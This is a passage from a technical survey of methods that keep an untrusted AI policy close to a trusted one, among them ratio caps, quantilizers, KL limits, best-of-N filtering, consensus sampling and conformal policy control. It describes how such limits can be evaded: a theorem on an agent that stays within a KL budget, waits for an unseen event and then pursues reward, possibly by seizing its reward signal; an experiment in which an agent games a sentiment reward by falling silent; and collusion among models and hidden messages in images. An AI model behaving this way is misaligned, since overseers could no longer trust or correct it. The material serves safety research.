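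The trusted policy is a model predictive controller. At each step, it uses an approximate model to plan a sequence of actions that keeps the system within its safety limits, carries out the first action and plans again. The untrusted policy is a neural network that learns by trial and error on the real system. A second network sets the untrusted policy's weight, λ(s), and adjusts it towards the value with the highest expected future reward. Frequently visited states have more influence on this training, so the weight tends to stay low in rarely visited ones. If the untrusted policy becomes optimal, the best weight is 1 and the trusted policy no longer affects the action.

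Tian and colleagues prove that the combined policy's expected reward differs from the trusted policy's by at most a constant times the weight λ(s) times the distance between the two proposed actions. The constant is large because it grows with the number of possible states. With 100 states, rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9, and reward and transition functions that change by at most one unit per unit of action, the constant is 10,000. If λ(s) is 1% and the actions differ by 0.1, the bound is 10, while total discounted reward can only range from −10 to 10. The bound is also uninformative for continuous states, which the tests used.

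The evidence for safety therefore comes mainly from experiments. The team simulated two versions of blood sugar control, a chemical reactor and a cart with a pole, and counted how many of the first 100 training episodes broke a safety limit. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Blood sugar | Blood sugar, complex model | Reactor | Cart and pole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
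| Trusted controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untrusted learner alone | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |
| Trusted controller plus learned correction | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

After training, RL-AR earned more reward than the trusted controller in all four tasks. It also earned more than the untrusted learner in three tasks and nearly matched it in the fourth. The learned correction is a useful comparison because it also starts from the trusted controller, but nothing restrains its changes.

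No failures in 500 episodes is strong evidence that RL-AR is safer than the learner alone, but it doesn't rule out rare failures. If the episodes were independent and equally risky, a true failure rate of up to about 0.6% per episode would still be consistent with that result at the 95% level. The tasks were also well suited to averaging, because each requires the system to keep a few quantities within a range, and none has an obstacle with a safe route on either side. For example, a dose of insulin halfway between two safe doses is likely to be safe too.

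RL-AR is also only as safe as its trusted policy. To imitate unusual patients, Tian and colleagues changed two parameters in the simple blood sugar task without updating the trusted controller's model. RL-AR had no failures under moderate changes. It began to fail when both parameters were well below half the values the model assumed, and in the most extreme cases it failed in all 100 episodes. The researchers traced every failure to the trusted controller, whose model was now misleading.

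### Averaging scores

Language models choose words, for which "halfway between" has no obvious meaning, so systems that combine them average scores instead. A model gives each possible next token a score called a logit. It then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. Averaging the logits of two models is the same as averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling:

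π_mix(a) = π0(a)^(1 − λ) × π1(a)^λ / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Averaging the logits of two policies can raise the risk even if both are equally safe. Suppose the third of three actions is harmful. The trusted policy gives the actions probabilities of 0.89, 0.01 and 0.10, and the untrusted policy gives them 0.01, 0.89 and 0.10. Choosing between the policies at random keeps the probability of harm at 10%, whatever the weight. Averaging their logits with equal weights gives the first two actions unnormalized probabilities of √(0.89 × 0.01), or about 0.094, and the third 0.10. After division by their total, 0.289, the probability of harm is about 35%.

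The policies favour different harmless actions. Averaging makes both of those actions less likely because each has a low probability under one of the policies. The harmful action has a 10% probability under both, so its share rises. The effect grows as the policies diverge. If the 0.01 in each policy becomes 0.0001, with the difference going to that policy's most likely action, the probability of harm rises to 84%. Putting less weight on the untrusted policy reduces the effect but does not remove it. In the original example, a weight of 10% still raises the probability of harm from 10% to nearly 15%.

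Averaging logits can also be safer than choosing between the policies at random. Suppose there is one harmful action and one harmless alternative, and the trusted policy gives the harmful action a probability of 0.0001 while the untrusted policy gives it 0.5. Choosing between the policies with equal probability does harm 25% of the time, but averaging their logits equally does harm only about 1% of the time. If the trusted policy gives an action zero probability, the logit average never takes it unless the untrusted policy has all the weight. Logit averaging is therefore more attractive when the trusted policy gives harmful actions zero or near-zero probability than when it merely takes them rarely.

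If the harmful actions have total probability h0 under the trusted policy and h1 under the untrusted one, their probability under the mixture is at most h0^(1 − λ) × h1^λ / Z. Z is 1 if the policies agree completely and falls as they diverge. A system with access to both policies' probabilities can calculate Z before it acts. If Z is low, averaging may be magnifying a risk.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, tested whether averaging logits can produce intermediate levels of caution. They trained separate models to do well on their worst 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of responses, where a smaller share means a more cautious model. For levels in between, they averaged the logits of two nearby models and compared the result with a single model that takes the desired level as an input. The table gives the average safety score over the stated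 worst share of responses in their main harmfulness test. Higher scores are safer.

| Worst share of responses | Logit average | Models trained at the two nearest levels | Single adjustable model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 7.20 | 8.48 and 7.01 | 8.54 |
| 40% | 8.08 | 8.72 and 7.49 | 8.71 |
| 60% | 8.45 | 8.87 and 8.78 | 9.08 |
| 80% | 8.54 | 9.16 and 8.74 | 9.19 |

At the 60% and 80% levels, the average scored worse than both of the nearest models. The standard deviation across five runs was about 0.2, so the smallest of these gaps could be chance. These results come from a model with only 70 million parameters. A second language model, used as a judge, also rated the single adjustable model above the logit average on all three tasks tested.

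Liu and colleagues attribute the weakness to the limits that the two original models' behaviour places on any average of their logits. The formula implies, for example, that the mixture's odds of choosing one next token over another always lie between the odds that the two models give. Suppose the best cautious reply begins with a question to the user, but both models are more likely to begin with an answer. Every average of their logits will then also be more likely to begin with an answer, whatever the weight. Further training can make the question the more likely opening.

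## Does staying close to a trusted policy limit harm?

Staying close to a trusted policy limits harm if no action becomes more than β times as likely as it is under that policy, because expected loss can then rise by at most a factor of β. A limit on the average difference from the trusted policy is much weaker. It can let an event that happens one time in a million under the trusted policy happen nearly 10% of the time.

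### The ratio bound

Let π be the combined policy, and suppose that π(a | s) ≤ βπ0(a | s) for every action a in every situation s. If the loss ℓ is never negative, then in each situation

Σ π(a | s)ℓ(s, a) ≤ β Σ π0(a | s)ℓ(s, a),

because each term on the left is at most β times the matching term on the right. Averaging over the situations gives R(π) ≤ βR(π0).

The proof requires only that the loss is never negative, so the bound also covers harms that nobody has thought to specify. Suppose the slow controller knocks over a parked bicycle in one delivery in 5,000 and nobody has noticed. A policy with β = 10 does so in at most one delivery in 500.

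With a trusted risk of 0.1% per task and a budget of 1%, the operator can set the ratio cap at β = 10. If the operator knew equally little about the untrusted policy but picked one policy at random for each task, the untrusted policy could get only 0.9% of tasks. The ratio cap lets it influence every task, but only by choosing among actions the trusted policy sometimes takes.

No factor smaller than β would be safe without more information, such as calibration data, because all of the loss might come from an action that has become exactly β times as likely.

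The bound also assumes that both policies face the same situations. In a task with many steps, earlier actions change later situations, so the cap has to apply to the whole sequence of actions. If each of 100 actions can be 1.05 times as likely as under the trusted policy, the sequence can be about 130 times as likely.

### Quantilizers

In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a simple way to meet the cap. Her quantilizer ranks the trusted policy's actions by a score, such as estimated speed. It keeps the top-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the trusted policy's probability, then picks one at random in proportion to its probability under the trusted policy. Each action it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely, so β = 1/q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer whose trusted distribution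 comes from human behaviour as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

Suppose human dispatchers choose routes for a delivery robot, and the route times are spread evenly between 20 and 60 minutes. One route in 1,000 crosses a frozen canal. The route planner scores that route as the fastest because its map doesn't include ice.

| Method | Average time | Deliveries over the ice |
| --- | --- | --- |
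| Human dispatchers | 40 minutes | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 22 minutes | 1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 20.2 minutes | 10% |
| Always the best score | 20 minutes | 100% |

The first quantilizer gets most of the possible speed but multiplies the risk by ten. The second multiplies the risk by ten again and saves less than two more minutes. Fast routes are common in this example. If only one route in 10,000 were fast, a quantilizer with q = 10% would take it once in 1,000 deliveries.

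*When to use quantilization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why Taylor's method is optimal under its assumptions. Suppose the operator knows only that the trusted policy's expected hidden loss is at most k. All of that loss could come from the action with the largest likelihood ratio, in which case another policy's expected loss would be that ratio times k. To guarantee a loss of at most βk, the operator must cap every ratio at β. The operator then gets the highest average score by using a quantilizer with q = 1/β, which gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, until the probabilities sum to 1.

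The essay adds that penalizing unusual actions is no substitute if the agent always picks the action with the highest score after the penalty. The agent still puts all its probability on one action, and if the trusted policy gives that action a probability of one in a million, the likelihood ratio is a million.

The same reasoning helps choose q. In the delivery example, the average time is 20 + 20q minutes. If the hidden harm under the dispatchers is worth at most 0.2 minutes per delivery, the worst-case total is 20 + 20q + 0.2/q minutes, which is lowest at q = 0.1. If the hidden harm could be worth 20 minutes or more, the best choice is q = 1, which leaves the trusted policy unchanged.

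### Where quantilizers fail

A quantilizer cannot remove harm that the trusted policy already does. If the dispatchers cause damage in 5% of deliveries, a quantilizer with q = 10% could cause damage in up to 50%. If the dispatchers' rate is 10% or higher, the bound guarantees nothing. The worst case is plausible when the score rewards the same thing that causes the harm. For example, the fastest crossings in a careful driver's log may be the few careless ones.

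Repeated use is a more serious weakness. MIRI reports that Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a human trader sells a large block of shares on 10% of days, chosen independently, and ten such days in a row would crash the market. The trader would cause a crash by chance in one in ten billion ten-day periods. A quantilizer with q = 10% that chooses afresh each day will sell every day if selling always scores highest, so the crash becomes certain.

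A quantilizer that instead chose among whole ten-day plans would cause the crash at most once in a billion periods. But it would have much less freedom, because a cap of 10 on the whole plan, shared equally among the days, limits each day's ratio to about 1.26. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to problems where actions affect later states and gives an algorithm that finds the policy in polynomial time.

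Hidden benefits can also undermine a quantilizer's guarantee. Suppose half of a trusted policy's actions do €1,000 of unmeasured good and the other half do €1,000 of unmeasured harm. The trusted policy's expected loss is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 50% might choose only the harmful half. According to the essay on quantilization, only imitating the trusted policy has a guarantee if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad. The essay describes such effects as likely for a fully autonomous system whose actions have far-reaching consequences, and leaves open whether narrower tasks meet Taylor's assumptions.

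### A limit on average divergence

Training methods for language models more often limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For a single decision it is

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π0(a)),

which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over the actions that π takes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Trust-region methods limit each update, but the limit that matters for safety is on the total distance from the trusted policy.

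A ratio cap of β guarantees that KL is at most log β. The reverse is false, because a huge ratio on a rare event adds little to the average. Suppose an event has a trusted probability of one in a million. A policy that raises it to p, and scales everything else down in proportion, has a KL of

p log(p/0.000001) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/0.999999).

Raising an event's probability from one in a million under the trusted policy to 9.5% requires a KL divergence of about 1 nat. A KL limit of 1 nat therefore lets the event become about 95,000 times as likely, while a ratio cap of 100 would hold it to 1 in 10,000. The KL limit would have to be about 0.00036 nats to give the same protection.

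Making the event rarer under the trusted policy barely helps. If the trusted policy causes the event with probability one in a billion, a policy within 1 nat of it can still cause the event 5.9% of the time. The ratio cap limits that probability to one in ten million.

KL does have one property that a safety limit needs. As long as it is finite, a policy cannot cause an event that the trusted policy never causes. Total variation distance, another common measure, lacks this property. A 1% limit on it lets a policy do something forbidden 1% of the time, even if the trusted policy never does it.

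### When the trusted policy is an imitation

An operator usually doesn't know exactly how likely trusted people are to take each action, so the system measures KL divergence from a model that imitates them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that limiting this divergence may fail to restrain a capable agent.

An agent can stay close to an imitation of people and still often do something people never do. Suppose the imitation does it 1% of the time. The KL from the people to the imitation is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation is good by the usual measure. But an agent that stays within 1 nat of the imitation can do it about 36% of the time, and the agent's KL from the people is then infinite.

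Their main theorem is about an idealized imitator that considers every program that could explain the behaviour it has observed, and gives shorter programs more weight.

1. Take any program that predicts people's behaviour well, and any simple event that has not happened yet.
2. Modify the program so that it predicts the same behaviour until the event happens, and after that predicts whatever earns nearly the highest possible reward.
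3. Both programs have made identical predictions so far, so no amount of past data can favour one over the other. The modified program has less weight only because it is longer.
4. If the modification takes Δ extra bits, the imitator gives the modified version at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
5. An agent that waits for the event and then pursues reward therefore has a KL of at most about Δ bits from the imitator over the rest of its life, however long that is.

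For example, if Δ were 100 bits, the switch would use about 69 nats, once. A budget that grew by 0.01 nats per action would be large enough after about 7,000 actions. The modification is short because the program can describe the reward and a search for good plans without listing the plans.

As training data grows, more events become familiar, so the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

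The theorem matters for safety only if nearly maximal reward is harmful, for example because the agent can get it by seizing control of the reward signal. Nobody can run the idealized imitator or calculate Δ for a real system. The theorem shows that better prediction alone doesn't make a KL limit safe, but it doesn't show how large a limit is dangerous in practice.

Their experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model. The agent played a teacher and the unmodified model played a student. A sentiment classifier rewarded the agent when the student's replies were positive. The agent started from the unmodified model's predictions, and its design kept its total KL divergence from them within a fixed budget for each 256-token conversation.

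With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it did the same less consistently. Most of the KL came from the first few turns, after which the model itself predicted that the silence would continue.

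A 10-nat budget can make a 1-in-22,000 event nearly certain. The researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people the model imitated. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as a judge, rated the unmodified model above the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent in 89%.

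Longer conversations with the same total KL budget did not make silence less frequent, although the average KL per token was lower. A per-token limit can therefore look strict even when the total it allows is large enough for a permanent change in behaviour. The test had only three usable agents at each budget, and the harm was only rudeness. It also did not test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple.

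### Pessimistic imitation and other remedies

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator so that it keeps every explanation of the trusted behaviour that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those explanations gives it.

| Action | Explanation A | Explanation B | Pessimistic imitator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Cross | 10% | 20% | 10% |
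| Reverse | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 20% |

Without the final row, the probabilities in the last column add up to only 80%. The remaining 20% is the probability that the imitator asks a person. If the true explanation is among those the imitator keeps, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the driver would. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then also within that KL divergence of the driver. The same is true of a ratio cap, because β times the imitator's probability is at most β times the driver's.

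The probability that the imitator asks for help tends to zero over time. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic problem, and Cohen and colleagues have not tested it. They suggest that several separately trained models might approximate it, but are reluctant to endorse this approach where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same explanation.

A ratio cap over the agent's whole life would also weaken the attack in the theorem. If the imitator assigns the reward-seeking continuation a probability of 2^−100, a cap of 1,000 keeps the agent's probability of following it below 10^−27. But 2^−100 is only the minimum the proof establishes, and a real imitator may assign harmful behaviour a much higher probability.

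Later work has tried to solve the problem through the reward instead. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that staying close to a reference policy suppresses useful improvements and leaves the faulty reward in place. They cite a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which the reward used for training kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while a better measure of quality rose and then fell.

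The method assumes that the true reward lies within some distance of the learned one. It minimizes the largest possible regret, which is how far the chosen policy falls short of the best policy for the true reward. In practice, this adds a bonus to responses that score well but that the model rarely produces. The method's peak score on a held-out measure of quality was 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training methods.

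These scores measure average quality and don't bound the probability of a rare harm. The method also has no trusted policy to fall back on. As the assumed error in the reward grows, the method's ideal solution approaches choosing uniformly among all possible responses, whereas tightening a ratio cap returns the system to the trusted policy.

### Contamination and amplification

Many systems select among a model's responses instead of training the model. In best-of-N sampling, the model generates N responses and the system returns the one with the highest learned score. A response can be returned only if at least one of the N draws produced it, so its probability is at most N times its probability in a single draw. Best-of-N therefore meets a ratio cap of N, and the basic bound applies.

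Operators often add a safety filter before the ranking. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) distinguishes two ways this combination fails. Contamination is the unsafe material the filter wrongly lets through. Amplification is the extra probability this material gains because the system then picks the highest-scoring response.

Suppose 1% of the model's responses are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe response. With N samples, the system returns one of these unsafe responses with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500. A more accurate filter only raises the number of samples needed to reach the same risk. If the unsafe share falls to ε, about 1/ε samples still give roughly a 63% chance of returning an unsafe response, even though the average errors of both the filter and the score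 shrink towards zero with ε.

A larger N can reduce the risk if safe responses dominate the very highest scores, but if unsafe responses dominate them, the chance that the winner is unsafe approaches 100% as N grows. In the paper's language-model experiments, unsafe outputs rose with N because unsafe responses became more likely to outrank every safe candidate.

As a remedy, the paper proposes limiting the chi-squared divergence from the distribution of responses that pass the filter. This measure averages the likelihood ratio itself, without the logarithm, and subtracts 1. If D is the limit and κ is the share of filtered responses that are unsafe, the final probability of an unsafe response is at most

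κ + √(Dκ(1 − κ)),

whatever the value of N.

Chi-squared is stricter than KL and looser than a ratio cap. A ratio cap of 100 guarantees a chi-squared divergence of at most 99 and a KL of at most 4.6 nats. The table gives the highest probability an event can have under each of these three limits.

| Probability under the reference policy | Ratio cap of 100 | Chi-squared limit of 99 | KL limit of 4.6 nats |
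| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 32% | 75% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 38% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 25% |

None of these limits corrects the filter's errors. If 2% of the responses that pass the filter are unsafe, a system that stays as close as possible to the filtered distribution returns an unsafe response 2% of the time. Wachi and colleagues also warn that limited selection may be no safer than best-of-N, depending on the score used.

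### When nobody knows which model is safe

All of these methods need a trusted policy that the operator can identify. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, consider an operator who has k models and believes at least s of them are safe, but doesn't know which. Choosing one at random would be dangerous because a single harmful model would raise the average risk.

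Consensus sampling picks a model at random, takes one response from it and calculates how probable that response is under every model. It accepts the response with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If the algorithm rejects a response, it tries again, and after R rejections it abstains. With k = 3 and s = 2, it always accepts a response that has a probability of 2% under all three models. If a response has a probability of 30% under one model and 0.01% under the other two, the algorithm accepts it about 0.1% of the time.

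The risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In any one round, the chance of returning a given response equals the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign it, which cannot exceed its average probability under the s safest models. Over R rounds, the chance is therefore at most R times that average. This is the ratio bound again, with β = R and a trusted policy that picks one of the s safest models at random. The operator does not need to identify these models or define harm.

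How often the system abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all responses, of the lower of the two probabilities. With k = 3, s = 2 and an overlap of 20%, the system abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. If the safe models have an average risk of 0.1% and the budget is 1% per response, R can be at most 10, so the system could abstain up to 35% of the time. A higher R would lower abstention but exceed the budget.

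The abstention guarantee also requires a majority of safe models. Even two harmless models may have almost no overlap on long texts, because they word the same answer differently. The method works much better for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on hidden messages, which may be undetectable from the output alone. Two sources generated ordinary images with the model Janus-Pro-7B, and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4.

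With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because both ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely, and the hostile source was conspicuous because it gave its own image a probability of 1. Separately trained models would probably abstain much more often. The guarantee applies to each response individually, so small leaks can add up over many responses.

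A hostile model can also give safe responses a very low probability, which makes consensus sampling reject them. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains. After R rejections, it takes the rejected responses with the highest acceptance probabilities and returns the one whose n − s highest probabilities have the largest sum, where n is the number of models.

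The paper measures safety by the share of requests answered by a safe model, so an abstention counts against the original method. Subtracting this share and the share of abstentions from the total gives the share answered by an unsafe model. The simulated results below are averaged over many settings.

| Setting and method | Safe model's response | Abstention | Unsafe model's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
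| Safe majority, original | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Safe majority, new version | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Colluding models, original | 1% | 83% | 16% |
| Colluding models, new version | 68% | 0% | 32% |

The new version returns far more usable responses, but it also returns an unsafe model's response to about twice as many requests. An operator who can send abstentions to a trusted fallback would have reason to prefer the original. Without a fallback, the new version looks better, especially under collusion, when unsafe models produce most of the few responses the original returns.

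The new version's risk bound has an additional term, the probability of R rejections times the risk of the response returned after them. The paper treats this term as negligible for large R, but that requires enough overlap. If each round has a 1% chance of acceptance, there is about a 90% chance that the first ten all fail, so with R = 10 the guarantee depends almost entirely on which rejected response is returned.

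## How can the limit be set from data?

An operator can set the ratio cap by using the trusted policy's past cases to estimate the risk at each possible cap. Starting from the most cautious value, the operator raises the cap until the estimate, with an allowance for one unseen case, exceeds the budget. Prinster and colleagues presented this method, conformal policy control, at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The method keeps average risk close to the budget if the situations don't change and the operator knows how likely each policy is to take each action.

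The ratio bound doesn't require data from past cases because it is based on the worst case for where the trusted policy's harm comes from. Such data can show that a much higher cap is safe.

### Estimating a new policy's risk from old records

Importance weighting estimates the untrusted policy's risk before that policy has acted. It multiplies each past loss by the likelihood ratio of the action that led to it:

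R(π1) = E[π1(A | X)/π0(A | X) × ℓ(X, A)],

where the average is over situations and actions in the trusted policy's records.

Suppose the delivery robot's logs contain 10,000 four-second gaps in traffic. The slow controller crossed in 200 of them and twice forced a car to brake, which counts as a violation. The fast controller would cross in 60% of such gaps instead of 2%, so each logged crossing counts 30 times. The fast controller's estimated risk is therefore 2 × 30/10,000, or 0.6% per gap, compared with 0.02% for the slow controller.

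The estimate is correct on average, but it depends mostly on a few records. One more forced stop in the 10,000 gaps would have raised the estimate from 0.6% to 0.9%.

### Why picking the boldest safe-looking policy fails

An operator could estimate the risk of many candidate policies this way and use the boldest one whose estimate is within the budget. But this favours candidates whose estimates happen to be too low, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

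An operator might have 20 candidate policies that all have a true risk of 2% per task, twice the budget of 1%. The operator tests each on 200 separate tasks and accepts any that fails at most twice. Each candidate has about a 24% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is over 99%. The operator will therefore almost always accept a policy that exceeds the budget, even though each risk estimate is unbiased by itself.

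Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in tests of PriceCheck, a system that decides which of a language model's answers to maths problems are reliable enough to give. In one test, they chose among 20 decision rules on each of 15 splits of the data, with the target that at most 0.5% of the answers given would be wrong. When they accepted any rule whose error rate on the calibration data was within the target, they could choose a rule on every split, but selected rules then exceeded the target on new data. When they corrected for the number of rules tested, they could choose a rule on only five splits, but none of those rules exceeded the target.

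### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) showed how to choose a setting from data without this bias, as long as making the setting more cautious never increases the loss. For example, a robot might cross only when a confidence score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold can only remove crossings, so it cannot cause a collision that a lower threshold would have avoided.

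Let L_i(t) be the loss in past case i at threshold t, and let B be the largest possible loss. The rule picks the lowest threshold at which

(L_1(t) + … + L_n(t) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 999 past cases, a 0-or-1 loss and a budget of 1% per case, the threshold must leave at most nine violations, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1%. The extra 1 counts the next case as a violation.

The proof compares the rule with one that nobody could use in practice.

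1. Imagine that the operator already knew the next case's losses, and chose the lowest threshold at which the average over all n + 1 cases was at most ε.
2. If the order of the cases carries no information, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected loss at that threshold is therefore at most ε.
3. The real rule assumes the largest loss B for the next case, so its threshold is at least as high.
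4. A higher threshold never increases the loss, so the expected loss under the real rule is also at most ε.

The rule also wastes little of the budget. If the losses have no jumps at any particular threshold, the expected loss is at least ε − 2B/(n + 1). In a test on images of gut polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the average share of each polyp that a model missed. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images, the model missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded the limit even though the average did not.

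Step 4 fails if a more cautious setting can increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to the maximum B, whatever the budget.

### How conformal policy control works

In Prinster and colleagues' conformal policy control, the cap changes the policy instead of the loss. It affects how often a robot takes the action that leads to a collision, but not how much harm the collision does.

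1. Start with a very small β. For each action, take the smaller of π1(a | x) and βπ0(a | x), then divide by the total, ψ, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A small enough β gives exactly the trusted policy, and a large enough one gives the untrusted policy.
2. Give each past case a weight w_i, which is the probability of its action under this clipped policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it.
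3. Add an imaginary case that has the largest possible loss, B, and the largest weight that any case could have, w_max.
4. Check whether the weighted average loss is within the budget:
(Σ w_i ℓ_i + w_max B)/(Σ w_i + w_max) ≤ ε.
5. If it is, raise β to the next value on a list and repeat. At the first value that fails, stop and use the last one that passed.

The system then needs to draw actions from the clipped policy. Calculating ψ exactly may be impossible when there are very many possible actions, such as whole sentences or protein sequences. Rejection sampling avoids this calculation. The system draws an action from the trusted policy and accepts it with probability π1/(βπ0), capped at 1. It keeps drawing until it accepts an action, and carries out only that one. When β is large, it is quicker to draw from the untrusted policy and accept with probability βπ0/π1, also capped at 1.

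Dividing by ψ makes β a looser limit than the ratio cap in the basic bound, because the ratio to the trusted policy can then be as large as β/ψ, the effective cap. In the four-second gap, clipping at β = 5 leaves 0.10 for crossing and 0.40 for waiting. After dividing by their total, ψ = 0.50, the robot crosses 20% of the time, ten times as often as the slow controller. The effective cap is also the average number of draws from the trusted policy that the system needs for each action it accepts.

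Data can allow a higher effective cap than the ratio bound does, depending on which actions caused the violations. With a trusted risk of 0.1% per task and a budget of 1%, the ratio bound allows an effective cap of 10. Suppose the operator has records of 100,000 tasks with 100 violations, and the weights average 1. The check also stops at about 10 if every violation came from an action that the clipped policy makes as likely as the cap allows, but the effective cap can rise to about 900 if every violation came from an action that the clipped policy takes no more often than the trusted policy does.

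### Why the search starts from the safe end

Lowering β does not always make the system safer. The three-action example from the discussion of averaging scores shows how large this effect can be. The trusted policy prefers the first action, the untrusted policy prefers the second, and both take the harmful third action 10% of the time.

| β | First action | Second action | Harmful action | Effective cap |
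| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 89% | 1% | 10% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 5% | 48% | 4.8 |
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 83% | 8.3 |
| 10 | 5% | 48% | 48% | 48 |
| 100 | 1% | 89% | 10% | 100 |

At β = 1, clipping cuts the probability of each harmless action to 0.01 but leaves the harmful one at 0.10. Dividing by the total, 0.12, gives the harmful action a probability of about 83%. An operator who found that β = 100 was safe and lowered it to 10 as an extra precaution would raise the risk from 10% to 48%.

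The effective cap always rises with β, though the risk may not. The ratio bound is therefore tightest at the lowest β, so it makes sense to start the search there. Because the search stops at the first failure, it cannot select a high β whose estimate is low by luck if any lower value on the list has failed. On artificial losses that could rise or fall with the setting, Prinster and colleagues found that a search from the safe end stayed within the target, while standard conformal risk control did not.

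Stopping at the first failure can also waste most of the untrusted policy's value. With a budget of 20% per action and plenty of data, the search in the three-action example would stop near β = 0.026. The combined policy would take the three actions about 78%, 2% and 20% of the time. It would do twice as much harm as the trusted policy and hardly ever use the untrusted policy's preferred action. The untrusted policy alone would do harm only 10% of the time, but the search would stop before reaching it because the values of β in between are dangerous.

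### What the theorem guarantees

Starting the search from the safe end does not guarantee that the risk stays within the budget, because a single case can have too much influence on which setting is chosen. Prinster and colleagues construct a counterexample for losses that depend directly on a setting. Two of its three cases serve as calibration data, and the third is the new case. Whichever case is new, the search picks the setting at which that case has its largest loss, which is 1.5 times the budget.

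The theorem for conformal policy control therefore includes a stability term:

R ≤ ε + max(ε, B − ε) × s.

R is the expected loss of the next action, averaged over both the calibration data and the new case. The term s is the average relative change in the chosen β when the operator swaps one calibration case for another. If the candidate values of β are 10% apart and about one swap in ten moves the choice by one step, s is about 1%.

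This addition matters more when the budget is small. With a 0-or-1 loss and s = 1%, a budget of 10% per action becomes a guarantee of 10.9%. A budget of 1% becomes about 2%, and a budget of 0.1% becomes about 1.1%, eleven times what the operator asked for.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The trusted policy's true risk is at most ε.
- Every loss lies between 0 and a known maximum, B.
- Any action that is possible under one policy is possible under the others. Mixing a small share of the trusted policy into the untrusted one helps to meet this condition.
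- The trusted policy itself passes the check, including the allowance for the unseen case. If it fails, the system simply uses the trusted policy.
- New situations come from the same distribution as the old ones.
- The operator keeps calibration data separate from training data and uses exact weights.

After several rounds of updates, the exact weights are usually impossible to calculate because they require a sum over every order the past cases could have occurred in. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all past cases as independent draws from a single mixture of the earlier policies, and estimate w_max from a sample of proposed actions. A sample can miss a rare action with a very large weight, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the method as they ran it. If ψ is known, the operator could use the effective cap as a firm upper limit on w_max in the first round, when all the data come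 from the trusted policy.

### Other results when caution can increase the loss

Two other papers from 2026 extend conformal risk control to losses that can rise as well as fall. Their methods adjust a setting that changes the loss, such as a threshold for filtering answers, while conformal policy control changes the policy.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, also relies on stability, but measures what happens when one case is removed instead of replaced. In one application, a classifier gives an answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, and the budget limits the error rate among the answers it gives. Raising the threshold can increase that rate if it removes more correct answers than wrong ones. The rate can exceed ε by at most

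2 × max(ε, 1 − ε) × K/(n + 1),

where K is the expected value of the largest shift in the threshold, in places on the list of cases ranked by confidence, when one case is removed. With 999 cases, a 10% budget and K = 5, the excess is at most 0.9 percentage points. Angelopoulos expects K to be small if the confidence scores rank answers reasonably well.

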